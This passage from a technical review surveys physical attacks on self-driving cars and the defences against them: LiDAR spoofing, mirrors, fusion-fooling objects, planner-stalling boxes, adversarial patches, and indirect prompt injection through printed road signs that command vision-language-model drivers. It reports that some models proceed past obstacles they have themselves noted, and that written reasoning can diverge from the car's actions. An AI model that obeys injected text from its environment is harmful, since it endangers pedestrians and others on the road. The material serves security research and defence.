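| Livox Horizon | Timing randomisation | 80% | Not simulated |
| Intel L515 | Timing randomisation | 91% | Not simulated |
| Robosense Helios | Timing randomisation | 25% overall, but much more at the height of a car | 10 of 10 |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Timing randomisation | 44%, but only 28 points | Not simulated |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 2% | 0 of 10 |

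Of the sensors that resisted the attack, only the XT32 did so because of a defence. The OS1-32 lost few points because the attack laser didn't match its unusual wavelength, so it might not resist a laser that did. Against the XT32, the attack still fooled Apollo's detector in up to 32% of simulated cases, but it never caused a collision, probably because the tracking software continued to track the car when the detector missed it.

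### An attack designed for fingerprinting

The XT32 was safe only as long as attack pulses rarely matched its secret gap. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that gets around this by sending pulses so close together that some pair nearly always has a gap within the sensor's tolerance, whatever the secret value is.

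A laser that fires this fast overheats and becomes too weak to override the real echo. The adaptive high-frequency removal attack therefore fires the laser at its highest rate only while the LiDAR is scanning the object the attacker wants to hide, and leaves it idle for most of the scan. The attacker needs to know roughly how the scan is timed, but not the moment of each shot or the secret gap.

In stationary tests, the attack removed 96% of the points in the target area on the XT32 and 100% on the Hesai AT128, another LiDAR with fingerprinting. The older removal attack removed at most about 20% on these sensors. Outdoors, the new attack hid a real car 12 metres from the XT32 with 98% success over 15 seconds. The XT32 had resisted every simulated trial in an earlier study, but the attackers designed the new method to get around its defence.

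Sato, Suzuki and colleagues then attacked the LiDAR of a moving car from the roadside, at speeds of up to 60 km/h and distances of up to 110 metres. Earlier physical attacks had reached at most 5 km/h and 15 metres. A person drove the car past a pedestrian standing beside the lane while the researchers tried to hide the pedestrian from the LiDAR.

The older attack worked on the Livox Horizon, which has timing randomisation but no fingerprinting. At 60 km/h, it hid the pedestrian in at least 96% of cases until the car was 20 metres away, which is roughly the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time. Higher speeds did not make the attack less effective.

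At 60 km/h, the adaptive attack on the AT128 succeeded every time beyond 40 metres, but only 50% of the time between 20 and 30 metres. The 50% figure is almost no evidence of the attack's effect, because at that distance the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time even without an attack. The clearest evidence comes from 50 to 70 metres, where the attack hid the pedestrian every time and the detector never missed them without it.

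In a separate test, the team attacked a vehicle that Autoware was driving. The vehicle hit an inflatable car at 5 km/h during a removal attack, and during an injection attack it braked to a stop from 15 km/h for a wall that wasn't there. This vehicle used the older VLP-32c, which has neither protection. The tests therefore covered high speed, a fingerprinting sensor and a car driving itself, but no single test combined all three. Neither study tested the LiDARs that Waymo builds for its own cars, because they are not on sale.

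Unlike injection attacks, removal attacks of this kind fill part of the point cloud with random noise, which rarely occurs naturally and should be fairly easy to detect. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues suggest that a car could respond by slowing down, but detecting the noise doesn't reveal which objects it hides.

Some defences from 2026 try to keep or recover the points that an attack would remove. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a LiDAR chip that fingerprints its pulses in both strength and timing, so an attacker has to match both. It has a range of up to 120 metres and protects 73% of the point cloud under attack. That might keep most objects visible, since in the tests on the Horizon an attack had to remove about 95% of a pedestrian's points to fool the detector completely. However, the detector could still miss a pedestrian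 if the lost 27% were concentrated on that person.

*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes a method for recovering the scene from the full waveform, the record of all the light reaching the sensor over time. Once an attack has turned the point cloud into near-random noise, software can recover almost nothing from it, but a real echo may survive in the waveform beside the false ones. Most LiDARs reduce the waveform to a single distance before passing on the data, so an existing car would probably need different hardware to use this method.

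Attackers can also target localisation that relies on matching LiDAR scans. Ordinary spoofing often fails in cities because there are many real walls and corners to match. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) overcame this by designing the shape and movement of the false points to mislead the matching. The paper's defence compares the car's motion as estimated from LiDAR with an estimate from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and don't respond to laser light. This defence detected the attack and reduced the resulting position error.

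### Mirrors

Fingerprinting verifies that a pulse came from the LiDAR, but not that it travelled in a straight line. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) exploited this gap with ordinary flat mirrors costing about $60 in total. The mirrors emit no light, so there is no false pulse to reject.

A mirror can send the LiDAR's beam to a real object and return the echo along the same path. The sensor assumes a straight path and computes

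measured distance = distance to the mirror + distance from the mirror to the object.

If the mirror is 6 metres away and the object is 5 metres from the mirror, the LiDAR registers an object 11 metres away in the direction of the mirror. This phantom has the shape of the real object because it is a reflection.

In tests on a campus, Yahia and colleagues placed mirrors at a corner so that the reflection of an approaching car's own side appeared in its planned path. With a small mirror area, Autoware's detector reported an unknown object. With larger areas, it reported a car with 65% and then 74% confidence. At 8 km/h, Autoware stopped for the phantom, either well before the turn or abruptly in the middle of it, depending on the mirror's angle. The researchers also used a mirror to hide a traffic cone, standing it in front of the cone and angling it to send the LiDAR beams elsewhere. The cone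 vanished from the LiDAR data at every angle they tried. The vehicle was stationary in that test and the cone was only 4 metres away, so it is less certain how well the method works on a moving car.

*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) defends against mirror attacks by using three physical clues to the path of the light. First, every phantom point lies in a direction that passes through the mirror. Second, the mirror is opaque, so the LiDAR could not have seen anything directly behind it. Third, the light reflects off the mirror twice, so if the mirror reflects a fraction ρ of the light, the echo keeps only ρ² of its strength. A mirror that reflects 80% of the light would leave 64%.

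On nine recordings of the earlier mirror attack, MirrorGuard removed 96.3% of the phantom's points and kept 99.99% of the other points. In a driving simulator, Autoware no longer stopped for the phantom. Five learned detectors trained on simulated mirrors removed far more real points than phantom ones when tested on the real recordings. MirrorGuard needed no such training because the geometry of a reflection is the same in simulation and in the real world.

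MirrorGuard covers a narrower range of attacks than readers might infer from its figures. It looks for a large, flat, bright board and a phantom that stays in view over several scans, so an adaptive attacker would try to violate one of these conditions. It does not cover curved or moving mirrors, or hidden objects. It also withholds points in the direction of a suspected mirror for at least half a second while it checks them. A car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in that time, which could matter if a real pedestrian stepped in front of the board.

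### Fooling two kinds of sensor

Fusion helps because cameras and LiDAR usually fail for different reasons. False LiDAR points don't make a car appear in the camera image, and a pedestrian projected onto the road produces no LiDAR points at the height of a person. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Hallyburton and colleagues found that earlier LiDAR spoofing attacks did not disrupt systems that combined the two sensors.

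The effect of attacking one sensor depends on what the system does when the sensors disagree. If it brakes only when both sensors report an object, an attacker can hide a pedestrian by blinding either one. If it brakes when either sensor reports an object, a phantom object in one is enough to stop the car. Real systems combine the sensor data in more complicated ways, but they still have to trade off missing real objects against braking for false ones.

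Hallyburton and colleagues got around the disagreement by making the false points fit the camera image. A single camera shows an object's direction but doesn't measure its distance, so a car in the image could be anywhere within a frustum, a pyramid-shaped region that widens with distance from the camera. If a real car is 40 metres ahead, an attacker can inject points at 15 metres inside the same frustum. The camera image then shows a car in the same direction as the object in the LiDAR data, and the fusion software may register a car at 15 metres. All eight perception systems in the study were vulnerable, including those that used fusion. The researchers could also mislead tracking by keeping the false points consistent over time.

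The attack exploits the assumption that two sensors agree only when both are correct. It is especially well suited to designs like Autoware's cluster method, which takes an object's label from the camera and its position from the LiDAR.

The frustum attack also has stricter requirements than an attack on LiDAR alone. It needs a real object in a suitable direction, and the attacker must control where the false points land. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues found that such control was possible only on the VLP-16, so timing randomisation would make the frustum attack much harder on a newer sensor. On the VLP-16, the attack may be stronger than Hallyburton and colleagues estimated, because their simulations assumed larger placement errors than later measurements showed. A size check might also help against the attack, because a car 1.8 metres wide at 40 metres fills the same angle as an object less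 than 0.7 metres wide at 15 metres, which is too narrow for a car.

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao and colleagues attacked both sensors with a single object. An object's shape affects where laser pulses strike it and how it looks to a camera. The researchers started with an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and used gradients to adjust its shape until the system could not detect it from either sensor's data. They could then 3D-print it and leave it in the road. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across different objects and fusion systems. In simulation, a car using an industry-grade driving system hit the object every time.

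The security of fusion had relied on attackers needing a separate attack for each sensor. The camera and the LiDAR both detect the printed object, so one change to its shape affects both. Fingerprinting doesn't prevent the attack either, because the echoes are genuine. The attacker must, however, design the object for the target networks, or for similar ones from which the attack will transfer. The attack also hides only that object, whereas a laser could hide a pedestrian who happens to be there.

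Sato, Suzuki and colleagues consider sensor fusion far from sufficient as a defence, partly because researchers have also found attacks on radar and ultrasonic sensors. Adding more LiDARs may help less than expected, since each one tends to cover a different area and an attacker may need to deceive only one. But the team's driving test is weak evidence against fusion, because the vehicle detected objects with LiDAR alone.

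Fusion still rules out the simplest attacks. A phantom object created by a laser or mirror on an empty road conflicts with the camera image, and a pedestrian hidden from the LiDAR is still visible to the camera. Yahia and colleagues propose a monitor that looks for such conflicts instead of averaging the sensors' outputs. They also tested a thermal camera, which showed no heat where the LiDAR detected a phantom car and showed the mirror in front of the cone as a cool patch on the warm road. Hot weather or a dirty lens would weaken this check.

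Additional sensors are most useful when they measure the quantity the attacker has falsified. An ordinary camera can expose a fake car, but radar or stereo vision is better at exposing a false distance. If the system can't tell which sensor is wrong, it can still slow down. That reduces the danger to a pedestrian hidden by the attack, but an attacker who only wants to hold up traffic would still succeed.

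## Attacks on planning and on language-model drivers

An attacker can hold up traffic without fooling a car's sensors. Two cardboard boxes beside the road can make a car stop permanently, even when it detects both correctly and neither is in its way. The weakness is in the planner's rules about how much room to leave. Cars that use language models have another weakness, because they may obey a command printed on a sign.

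### Boxes, bicycles and a cautious planner

A modular planner usually has three layers. Route planning picks the roads, behavioural planning decides whether to continue, stop or change lanes, and local planning turns that decision into a trajectory. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched the behavioural planners of Apollo and Autoware for situations that make them so cautious that the car can't finish its journey. The attacker could use only ordinary objects in permissible places, such as rubbish beside the lane, a parked bicycle or another car driving normally. The researchers excluded obstacles in the lane itself, because any driver would stop for those.

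Apollo's lane-following code checks whether the car fits between the objects on either side, and it adds a safety buffer of 0.4 metres to each object. If two boxes stand just outside the edges of a 2.7-metre lane, the minimum width for urban areas, the planner calculates

free width = 2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres.

Apollo's default car is 2.11 metres wide, so the planner treats an empty lane as blocked. On a single-lane road, the car stops permanently.

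By the same formula, a 3-metre lane would leave 2.2 metres and the car would continue. Autoware keeps larger buffers, which makes it vulnerable on wider lanes too. Wan and colleagues marked out a 3.5-metre lane in a car park, set up the attack with a cardboard box and a bin, and recorded LiDAR data while a person drove along the lane. When they ran Autoware on the recordings, it detected both objects correctly, and its planner returned a decision to stop in every frame. The planner always requires the same clearance, whereas a person would slow down and pass with less.

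Another of Apollo's rules covers junctions where every road has a stop sign. The car lists the vehicles and bicycles that arrived before it and waits until they have left. The code counts any bicycle within 5 metres of a lane's centre as waiting in that lane, even if it has no rider. Even a typical motorway lane is only 3.6 metres wide, so bicycles parked at the roadside go on the list and never leave it. In simulation, the car waited indefinitely at an empty junction.

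Wan and colleagues found nine such weaknesses in three planners. Their program moved the objects repeatedly and kept the arrangements that brought the planner's code closest to an unnecessary stop or a similar decision. Seven of the nine could stop the car permanently. One of the nine looked like a programming mistake, and the other eight came from overcautious thresholds and logic, which makes them hard to repair. A smaller buffer would get the car past the boxes but also bring it closer to everything else. The team suggests adjusting the buffer to the car's speed, since a slow car needs less room.

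Commercial planners may have different rules from these open-source ones, but Wan and colleagues also describe a video of a Waymo car stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that didn't block the road. The screen inside the car showed its surroundings correctly, so they suspect the planner was at fault, though there is no official account of the cause. The car called remote operators twice, and their help made things worse.

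### Cones on the bonnet

In July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel stopped driverless Waymo and Cruise cars in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars stayed where they were until someone took the cones off. The group was protesting against the expansion of robotaxi services, which state regulators were about to vote on, and Waymo called the tactic vandalism.

The exact rule that stopped the cars isn't public, but the principle is probably that a car shouldn't drive off with an unexplained object against its front. This is sensible, because the object might be a person or block a sensor. The rule also relies on the object being there by accident and on somebody soon clearing it away. A human driver would get out and remove the cone in seconds, but an empty robotaxi can only wait for help.

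The cone works even if the car misreads nothing, so it isn't strictly an adversarial input. The protesters needed no access to the software and no calculation. In NIST's terms, this was an attack on availability. It worked against commercial cars on public streets, which few attacks in the research literature have done. Engineers could let the car ignore objects on its bonnet, but that would be dangerous if the object were a person.

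### Misleading movements

A self-driving system predicts where other road users will go partly from how they move, so an attacker can mislead it by driving in a particular way. A car 2.1 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.7 metres to spare on each side. If it drifts sideways at 0.2 metres per second for half a second, it moves only 10 centimetres. A predictor that simply extended this drift for five seconds would place the car a metre to the side, across the lane line. Learned predictors use more information than the latest movement, but they still have to infer a driver's intention from a short track.

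In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Zhang and colleagues searched for small changes to normal vehicle trajectories that caused the largest prediction errors. Across three models and three datasets, the error rose by more than 150%. Their case studies suggest that an attacker who drove such a trajectory near a self-driving car could cause it to make an unsafe decision, such as braking hard because it wrongly predicted that the attacker would cut in.

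The victim's sensors can measure the other car's position correctly throughout the attack, which exploits the assumption that people's movements show where they want to go. The attack is harder to carry out than the cone protest because the attacker has to stay close to the victim and follow a computed path fairly precisely. Smoothing the measured track before prediction may also remove some of the effect.

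Apollo's rule for changing lanes has a simpler version of this weakness. Its code treats a car as occupying the target lane if any part of the car comes within 2.5 metres of the lane's centre. On most roads, a car following closely in the victim's own lane meets this condition. In simulation by Wan and colleagues, the victim gave up a change into an empty lane and missed its best route. An attacker could keep following the victim along each new route, and in the worst case the victim would never reach its destination.

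### How text in the scene becomes an action

An engineer can find Apollo's 0.4-metre buffer in the code and change it. In a driving system built around a language model, much of the decision depends on learned parameters, and there may be no such line to change. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write the basic design of a vision-language model as

y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p)),

where I is the camera image, p is the text prompt and y is the output.

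The vision encoder f_v turns the image into a series of vectors, which are lists of numbers. The prompt might describe the task and ask what the car should do next. The tokeniser f_t divides it into short pieces of text and turns each piece into a vector of the same kind. The language model f_l processes both sets of vectors together and produces an answer piece by piece. In some systems the answer is a command such as "brake", which ordinary control software carries out. A vision-language-action model outputs the trajectory itself.

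A language-model driver combines text from its prompt with words its camera sees on road signs, after both have been converted into vectors. This design does not guarantee that the model will treat the prompt as an instruction and the sign only as part of the scene. Training also discourages a strict separation, because drivers have to act on written words such as "road closed". An attacker can therefore put a command into material that the model processes, without typing anything into the system. Security researchers call this weakness indirect prompt injection.

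### Printed commands

Attacks that use a written sign don't always work. Burbano and colleagues tested DriveLM, a research system for driving with a language model, by showing it a sign that read "Proceed" while pedestrians were crossing. DriveLM still chose to stop, but when they changed only the sign's colours, it chose to proceed.

CHAI, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", automates the search for signs that work. A language model first generates short phrases, receives feedback on how the target model responds, and builds a small dictionary. A search program then varies the phrase and its colours together, favouring combinations that succeed across many images. The attacker doesn't need the target model's internal parameters, but must be able to query it and must know the prompt its operators gave it.

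Burbano and colleagues tested two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight InternVL2.5 8B, in three scenarios. A drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing, another drone had to find a police car, and DriveLM had to choose a driving action from street images. An attack succeeded if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

The reported 81.8% success on DriveLM is for GPT-4o, on still images that the team had also used to design the signs. On new images, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer 81.9% of the time with a sign and 2.1% without one. InternVL gave it 51.3% of the time with a sign and 33.1% without one, so the sign added about 80 percentage points for GPT-4o and only 18 for InternVL. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's better reading, which would mean that a more capable model is easier to command in this way.

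The wording of the signs mattered more than their appearance. In a narrower DriveLM test, where the attacker only wanted the car to proceed, phrases from the dictionary in plain colours succeeded against GPT-4o 66% of the time, and adjusting the colours raised this to 84%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in single examples, so people nearby might not understand the command the car follows.

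The team then printed the signs and tested them on a small robotic car with another robot blocking its way. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly gave the command to proceed 4% of the time. This rose to 88% with a sign on the other robot and 93% with a sign beside the path. For InternVL, the rates were 17%, 54% and 42%. These rates come from photographs taken by the robot's camera under varying conditions, so they measure wrong commands, not collisions.

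In one of these trials, GPT-4o wrote that the car could collide if it moved forward, then cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. Its description of the scene included the obstacle, so a better detector would not have helped. The attack exploits the assumption that a written instruction comes from someone entitled to give it.

Burbano and colleagues used off-the-shelf models without special training for driving and did not test a production car. A commercial system may give such a model much less control. The results show that this kind of design has the weakness, but they are weak evidence of how often a robotaxi would obey a sign.

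### Patches against driving models

Patterns without any words can also work on models built for driving. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) attacked three such models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the driving simulator CARLA. They placed a computed patch on a bus shelter near a crosswalk to make the model recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian, and another on a motorway billboard to make it recommend turning right into a concrete barrier. They optimised each patch by averaging over slightly different views, as in the camera attacks described above, but estimated the gradient from the models' answers.

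Some of the errors came from perception. At the crosswalk, Dolphins mentioned the pedestrian in 92% of frames without the patch and in 21% with it. Perception can't explain other errors. On the motorway, LeapVAD mentioned the barrier in 52% of attacked frames but recommended the right turn in 82%. These shares add up to 134%, so in at least 34% of attacked frames it must have mentioned the barrier and recommended turning towards it.

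The errors also persisted over consecutive frames, so a safety filter that waits for several frames to agree would not have caught them. The longest run of wrong recommendations averaged six to eight frames, spaced half a second apart, which is about three seconds or more. A car at 30 km/h travels 25 metres in three seconds.

The ranking of the three models is less convincing. OmniDrive had the lowest overall success rate, but the team described it as the most vulnerable when analyzing the results by distance. The team also tested each patch only in the kind of scene it was designed for. Burbano and colleagues found patches much weaker in their drone-landing scenario, where one covering 5.5% of the image fooled a different model only 10% of the time. Patches clearly can work against driving models, but the success rate may depend heavily on the scene and the model.

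Such patches also transfer to models they were not computed for. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, computed patches for each of the same three models and tested them on the other two. Transferred patches steered the output in 65% to 79% of frames, compared with 79% to 89% for patches used on their original model. The reported transfer rates of 73% to 91% are relative to a patch's success on its original model. The researchers suspect that similar vision encoders explain much of the transfer, which is plausible, but three models are too few to separate the encoder's effect from other factors. If they are right, two manufacturers that use different language models but similar vision encoders could still be vulnerable to the same patch.

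Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, digitally altered recorded driving videos to disturb how a model connects one frame with the next. They computed the changes on a separate video model, then tested them on other models. On the nuScenes recordings, the attack changed 97% of the descriptions from Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model, but only 47% of those from Dolphins, a model trained for driving, so driving-specific training may help. But the team measured success by how many words the old and new descriptions shared, and the wording can change without making a description dangerous.

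### Corrupted instructions and written reasoning

Some driving models write out their reasoning before they produce a trajectory, which should let engineers check why the car acts as it does. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested this in two such models from NVIDIA, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5. They corrupted the text instruction with odd capitals, scrambled words and wrong characters, and left the camera images unchanged. An attacker would need access to the text input, which a passer-by doesn't have. Similar errors could arise by accident when a car transcribes a passenger's speech.

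The team's highest figure, 89%, is for changing one element of Alpamayo 1's reasoning in an open-loop test, where the model's output doesn't steer anything and the attacker can try many corruptions. In the closed-loop test, the output steered a simulated car, and each instruction received one random corruption. The attack changed the reasoning in up to 62% of these runs. It pushed the car off its normal path in 72% of runs for Alpamayo 1 and 48% for Alpamayo 1.5, probably because small errors accumulate as the car moves.

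Changes in the reasoning were only weakly related to changes in the trajectory. Sometimes only the reasoning changed, and sometimes the trajectory changed while the reasoning stayed almost the same. A monitor that uses the reasoning to check whether the car is safe could therefore miss a dangerous manoeuvre.

Both models largely ignored malicious instructions in clean text, which seems to contradict CHAI. The difference might come from Alpamayo's training for driving, or from the fact that the command arrived as text and not on a sign. Teymoorianfard and colleagues didn't test printed signs, so the question is open. A simple filter that corrected spelling and removed odd characters cut the overall success rate against Alpamayo 1's reasoning from 84% to 43%, but it would not help against a correctly spelled sign.

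### World models

A world model predicts how a scene will develop, and developers use some world models to generate artificial driving videos for training and testing. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) attacked two of these, DriveDreamer and DriveDreamer2, in *When World Models Dream Wrong*. Both generate video from a detailed map and boxes that mark the positions of vehicles. With full access to the models' parameters, the researchers made small changes to the internal representation of the map and boxes that could make a vehicle appear or vanish while the video still looked realistic.

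These models don't steer a car, so the danger is indirect. When Guo and colleagues used the altered videos for training, object detection became about 4% worse and planning about 20% worse. The attack exploits the assumption that a realistic video matches the map and boxes the model generated it from. It requires access to the developer's tools, so it resembles sabotaging the training process more than attacking a car from the roadside.

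The success rates in this research measure such different things that ranking the attacks by them would be misleading:

| Source | Tested on | Access | Meaning of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burbano and colleagues | Still street images, no simulator for driving | Black-box, with knowledge of the prompt | The model gives the attacker's command | 81.8% for GPT-4o, 54.7% for InternVL |
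| Fernandez and colleagues, patches | CARLA | Black-box | Share of frames with the unsafe recommendation | 73.5% to 76.0% |
| Fernandez and colleagues, transfer | CARLA | Black-box, target model unknown | Success relative to the original model | 73% to 91% |
| Bin Jahlan and colleagues | Recorded videos, no simulator | Black-box, using a separate model | Changed wording in the description | 46% to 97% |
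| Teymoorianfard and colleagues | AlpaSim | Black-box, with access to the text input | Sustained extra deviation from the recorded path | 72% and 48% |
| Guo and colleagues | nuScenes data, no simulator | White-box | Judges see the intended change in the video | At most 55% by human judges, 30% by GPT-5 |

Only the AlpaSim result measures where a car went, and that car was simulated.

### Common sense and new inputs

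The main argument for putting language models into cars is that they should handle rare situations better. Engineers can't write rules or collect training data for everything that might happen on a road, but a model with broad general knowledge may work out a sensible response. It might recognise that two boxes beside a lane are just rubbish, which Apollo's fixed buffer cannot do. The argument is plausible, and Burbano and colleagues accept it as the reason for using these models. But none of the attack studies above measured this benefit, so they can't show whether it outweighs the new risks.

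The ability to follow written instructions accounts for part of both the benefit and the risk of language-model drivers. A construction worker may hold up a sign that overrides the usual rules, and a useful driver has to obey it. Burbano and colleagues therefore reject two obvious defences. Filtering out all text would remove much of what makes the model useful. Accepting instructions only from authenticated people could work in a household, but a public street has no fixed list of people entitled to direct traffic. They argue that the model must judge whether an instruction is appropriate in the situation. This may be achievable, since GPT-4o's explanation contained the information it needed to reject the sign, but they leave such defences to future work.

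The success rates for signs and patches are based on the model's recommendations before any other part of the system checks them. In a hybrid design like Waymo's, a separate layer checks the trajectory and would probably block a command to drive into a pedestrian whom the LiDAR detects. But it might well accept a command to stop, or to turn into the wrong empty street, because neither would cause a collision. An attacker could still hold up traffic this way, as the protesters did with their cones.

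A language model may well help with rare events that nobody planned, but it won't necessarily help with events that an attacker designs, because the attacker can try one sign after another on a similar model until one works. On present evidence, a language model is easier to defend as an adviser to a separate planner than as the car's only driver.

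## When a fooled sensor leads to a wrong manoeuvre

Most of the success rates in the previous sections measure model-level success, which is how often a single component gives a wrong output, such as the share of video frames in which a detector misses a stop sign. System-level success means that the car itself does the wrong thing, for instance by driving over the stop line. The two can differ widely. A detector can miss a sign in most frames while the car still stops normally, but half a second of wrong labels can make the car lose its forecast of where a nearby vehicle is going.

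### How an error passes through the car

In a modular car, an error in a camera frame first reaches the tracker, which doesn't rely on single frames. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses one set of tracker settings from Apollo, with which the tracker adds an object after four consecutive detections and drops it only after six consecutive misses. If an attack makes the detector miss a stop sign in half of all frames, independently of each other, the chance that it misses any given six frames in a row is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If the attack works in 98% of frames, the chance is 0.98⁶, or 89%.

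The distance at which the misses occur also matters. A car travelling at speed v that brakes with deceleration a needs

d = v² / (2 × a)

to stop. At 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, with hard braking of 6 metres per second squared, d is 15 metres. If the tracker has the sign on its list when the car is 15 metres away, the car can stop. The attack must therefore work before that point, while detections at closer range come too late to help the car.

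*SoK*, the 2025 survey of sensor attacks, traces how sensor errors affect the rest of a modular system. Fusion can remove an error when another sensor contradicts it, though researchers had tested only 4 of the survey's 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system with fusion. The car usually doesn't need to respond to a false object far from its path. Other errors matter only in some situations. For example, a misread sign is dangerous at a busy junction but may be harmless at an empty one.

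Full driving software also contains checks that simplified research versions leave out. Researchers have attacked neural predictors, but Apollo uses that kind of predictor only when another vehicle is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, it predicts mainly from the lanes. It may also skip prediction for objects that barely move. One published attack slightly shifts the detected position of a parked car so that the victim brakes to let it pull out. This would probably fail in Apollo, because the software wouldn't predict a path for a parked car.

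The same modules can also make an error larger. An attacker with a laser would struggle to create a convincing false car within five metres, where it would force an emergency stop. But if a false car farther away seems to be moving towards the victim's lane, the tracker assigns it a speed and the predictor extends its path, so the planner may brake hard to avoid a collision predicted a few seconds ahead. According to the survey, this attack is more feasible than creating a false car at close range. The attacker must still place false points accurately over many frames, which timing randomisation in newer LiDARs makes difficult.

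The survey's team demonstrated three such chains by inserting errors into recorded nuScenes data. Switching a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second made the tracker drop the car and start a new track. That track was too short for the predictor to use, so the car had no predicted path even though the detector still reported an object there. Delaying the LiDAR data by one second made a fusion network miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. An error of less than a metre in the self-driving car's estimate of its own position made another vehicle seem about to accelerate towards it. These experiments show what would follow from each error, but the team didn't use a physical attack to cause any of them.

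### Stop signs that fooled the detector but not the car

Wang, Luo and colleagues were the first to measure how much of a stop-sign attack's effect survives this process. They tested three published attacks on four detectors, in five combinations. They printed the altered signs, filmed them from the road from 45 metres away down to 4, and measured how often each detector found the sign at each distance. They then simulated a car with a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers, and dropped detections to match the measured rates. The car made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

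On average, the attacks made the detectors miss the sign about 45% of the time, and the most effective one did so 71% of the time, but the simulated car never crossed the stop line.

The 71% also overstates the stickers' effect. It averages nine distance bands, and in the five farthest, beyond 20 metres, the detector didn't find the clean sign either. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one. The stickers helped the attacker only within 10 metres, by which time a car at 25 mph should already be braking. An attack on a better detector, YOLO v3, worked well from far away, but at 15 to 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames, which was early enough for a car at 30 mph to stop.

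The team then redesigned the attacks for the whole car. Earlier attackers had optimised their patterns as if the sign were equally likely to appear at every size. A sign of real size L at distance D appears in the image at size

s = f × L / D,

where f is the camera's focal length. A car at constant speed spends much longer seeing the sign small than large, and the share of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s². The team weighted the sizes accordingly. They also concentrated on the distances that matter, from where the detector can first find the sign to where the car must brake. Together, these changes raised the share of runs in which the car crossed the line from zero to about 70%. Either change alone raised it to less than 30%.

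The original attacks caused no violations partly because of the car's settings. In a separate test at 35 mph, one original attack caused violations in up to half the runs when the car braked gently, at 3.4 metres per second squared, and in none when it braked at 6. By the formula above, gentle braking lengthens the stopping distance from about 20 metres to 36, so the car has to recognise the sign from much farther away, where attacks work best. The finding that original attacks cause no violations also doesn't extend to every kind of object. A published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from detectors led to simulated collisions in 47% of runs in its original form and 82% after it was redesigned.

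### Four commercial cars

Simulations can't show whether cars on sale have the same weaknesses as research models. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested the sign readers of four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. They name five candidates, made by Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, but don't say which one they left out. They call the four tested cars C1 to C4.

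The team used three attacks that hide signs: the stickers by Eykholt and colleagues and two later methods, SIB and FTE. They couldn't inspect the software in the cars, so they computed the patterns for each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. This gave six patterns for each type of sign. C1 reads only stop signs, C3 and C4 read only speed-limit signs, and C2 reads both, so there were five pairs of car and sign type. With six patterns for each pair, there were 30 combinations.

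The researchers put the signs on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons and drove past at 5 mph, three times for each combination. An attack succeeded if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed to know about it.

| Car and sign | Remembers a sign after it disappears | Patterns that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
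| C3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Two patterns hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs, and the other 28 combinations failed every time. The success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. Part of this gap may come from the stricter test, because the original papers mostly counted frames and this study counted whole passes.

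The published rates were a poor guide to which attack would work. FTE had the highest rate, 90%, and had fooled one unnamed commercial vehicle, but it failed in every combination here. One of the two successes came from the stickers, which had the lowest rate, 19%.

Three runs are too few to say much about any single combination. An attack that works a third of the time would still fail three times in a row in about 30% of cases. Chance is much less likely to explain all 28 failures. The team explains that testing one car already took more than two hours and that the light would have changed during a longer session.

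The cars were also displaying traffic signs to a human driver. The study measured whether the driver received that information, so even the two successful attacks don't show that a car would have failed to stop.

### Remembering a sign until the car passes it

Wang, Xie and colleagues investigated why so few attacks worked. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 retained the sign every time, whereas an ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds. The team calls this spatial memorisation, meaning that the car stores a sign's type and position until it has passed that position, however long that takes.

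An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store it. Someone who wants the car to report a false sign needs to succeed only once. If there are n independent moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, then

chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

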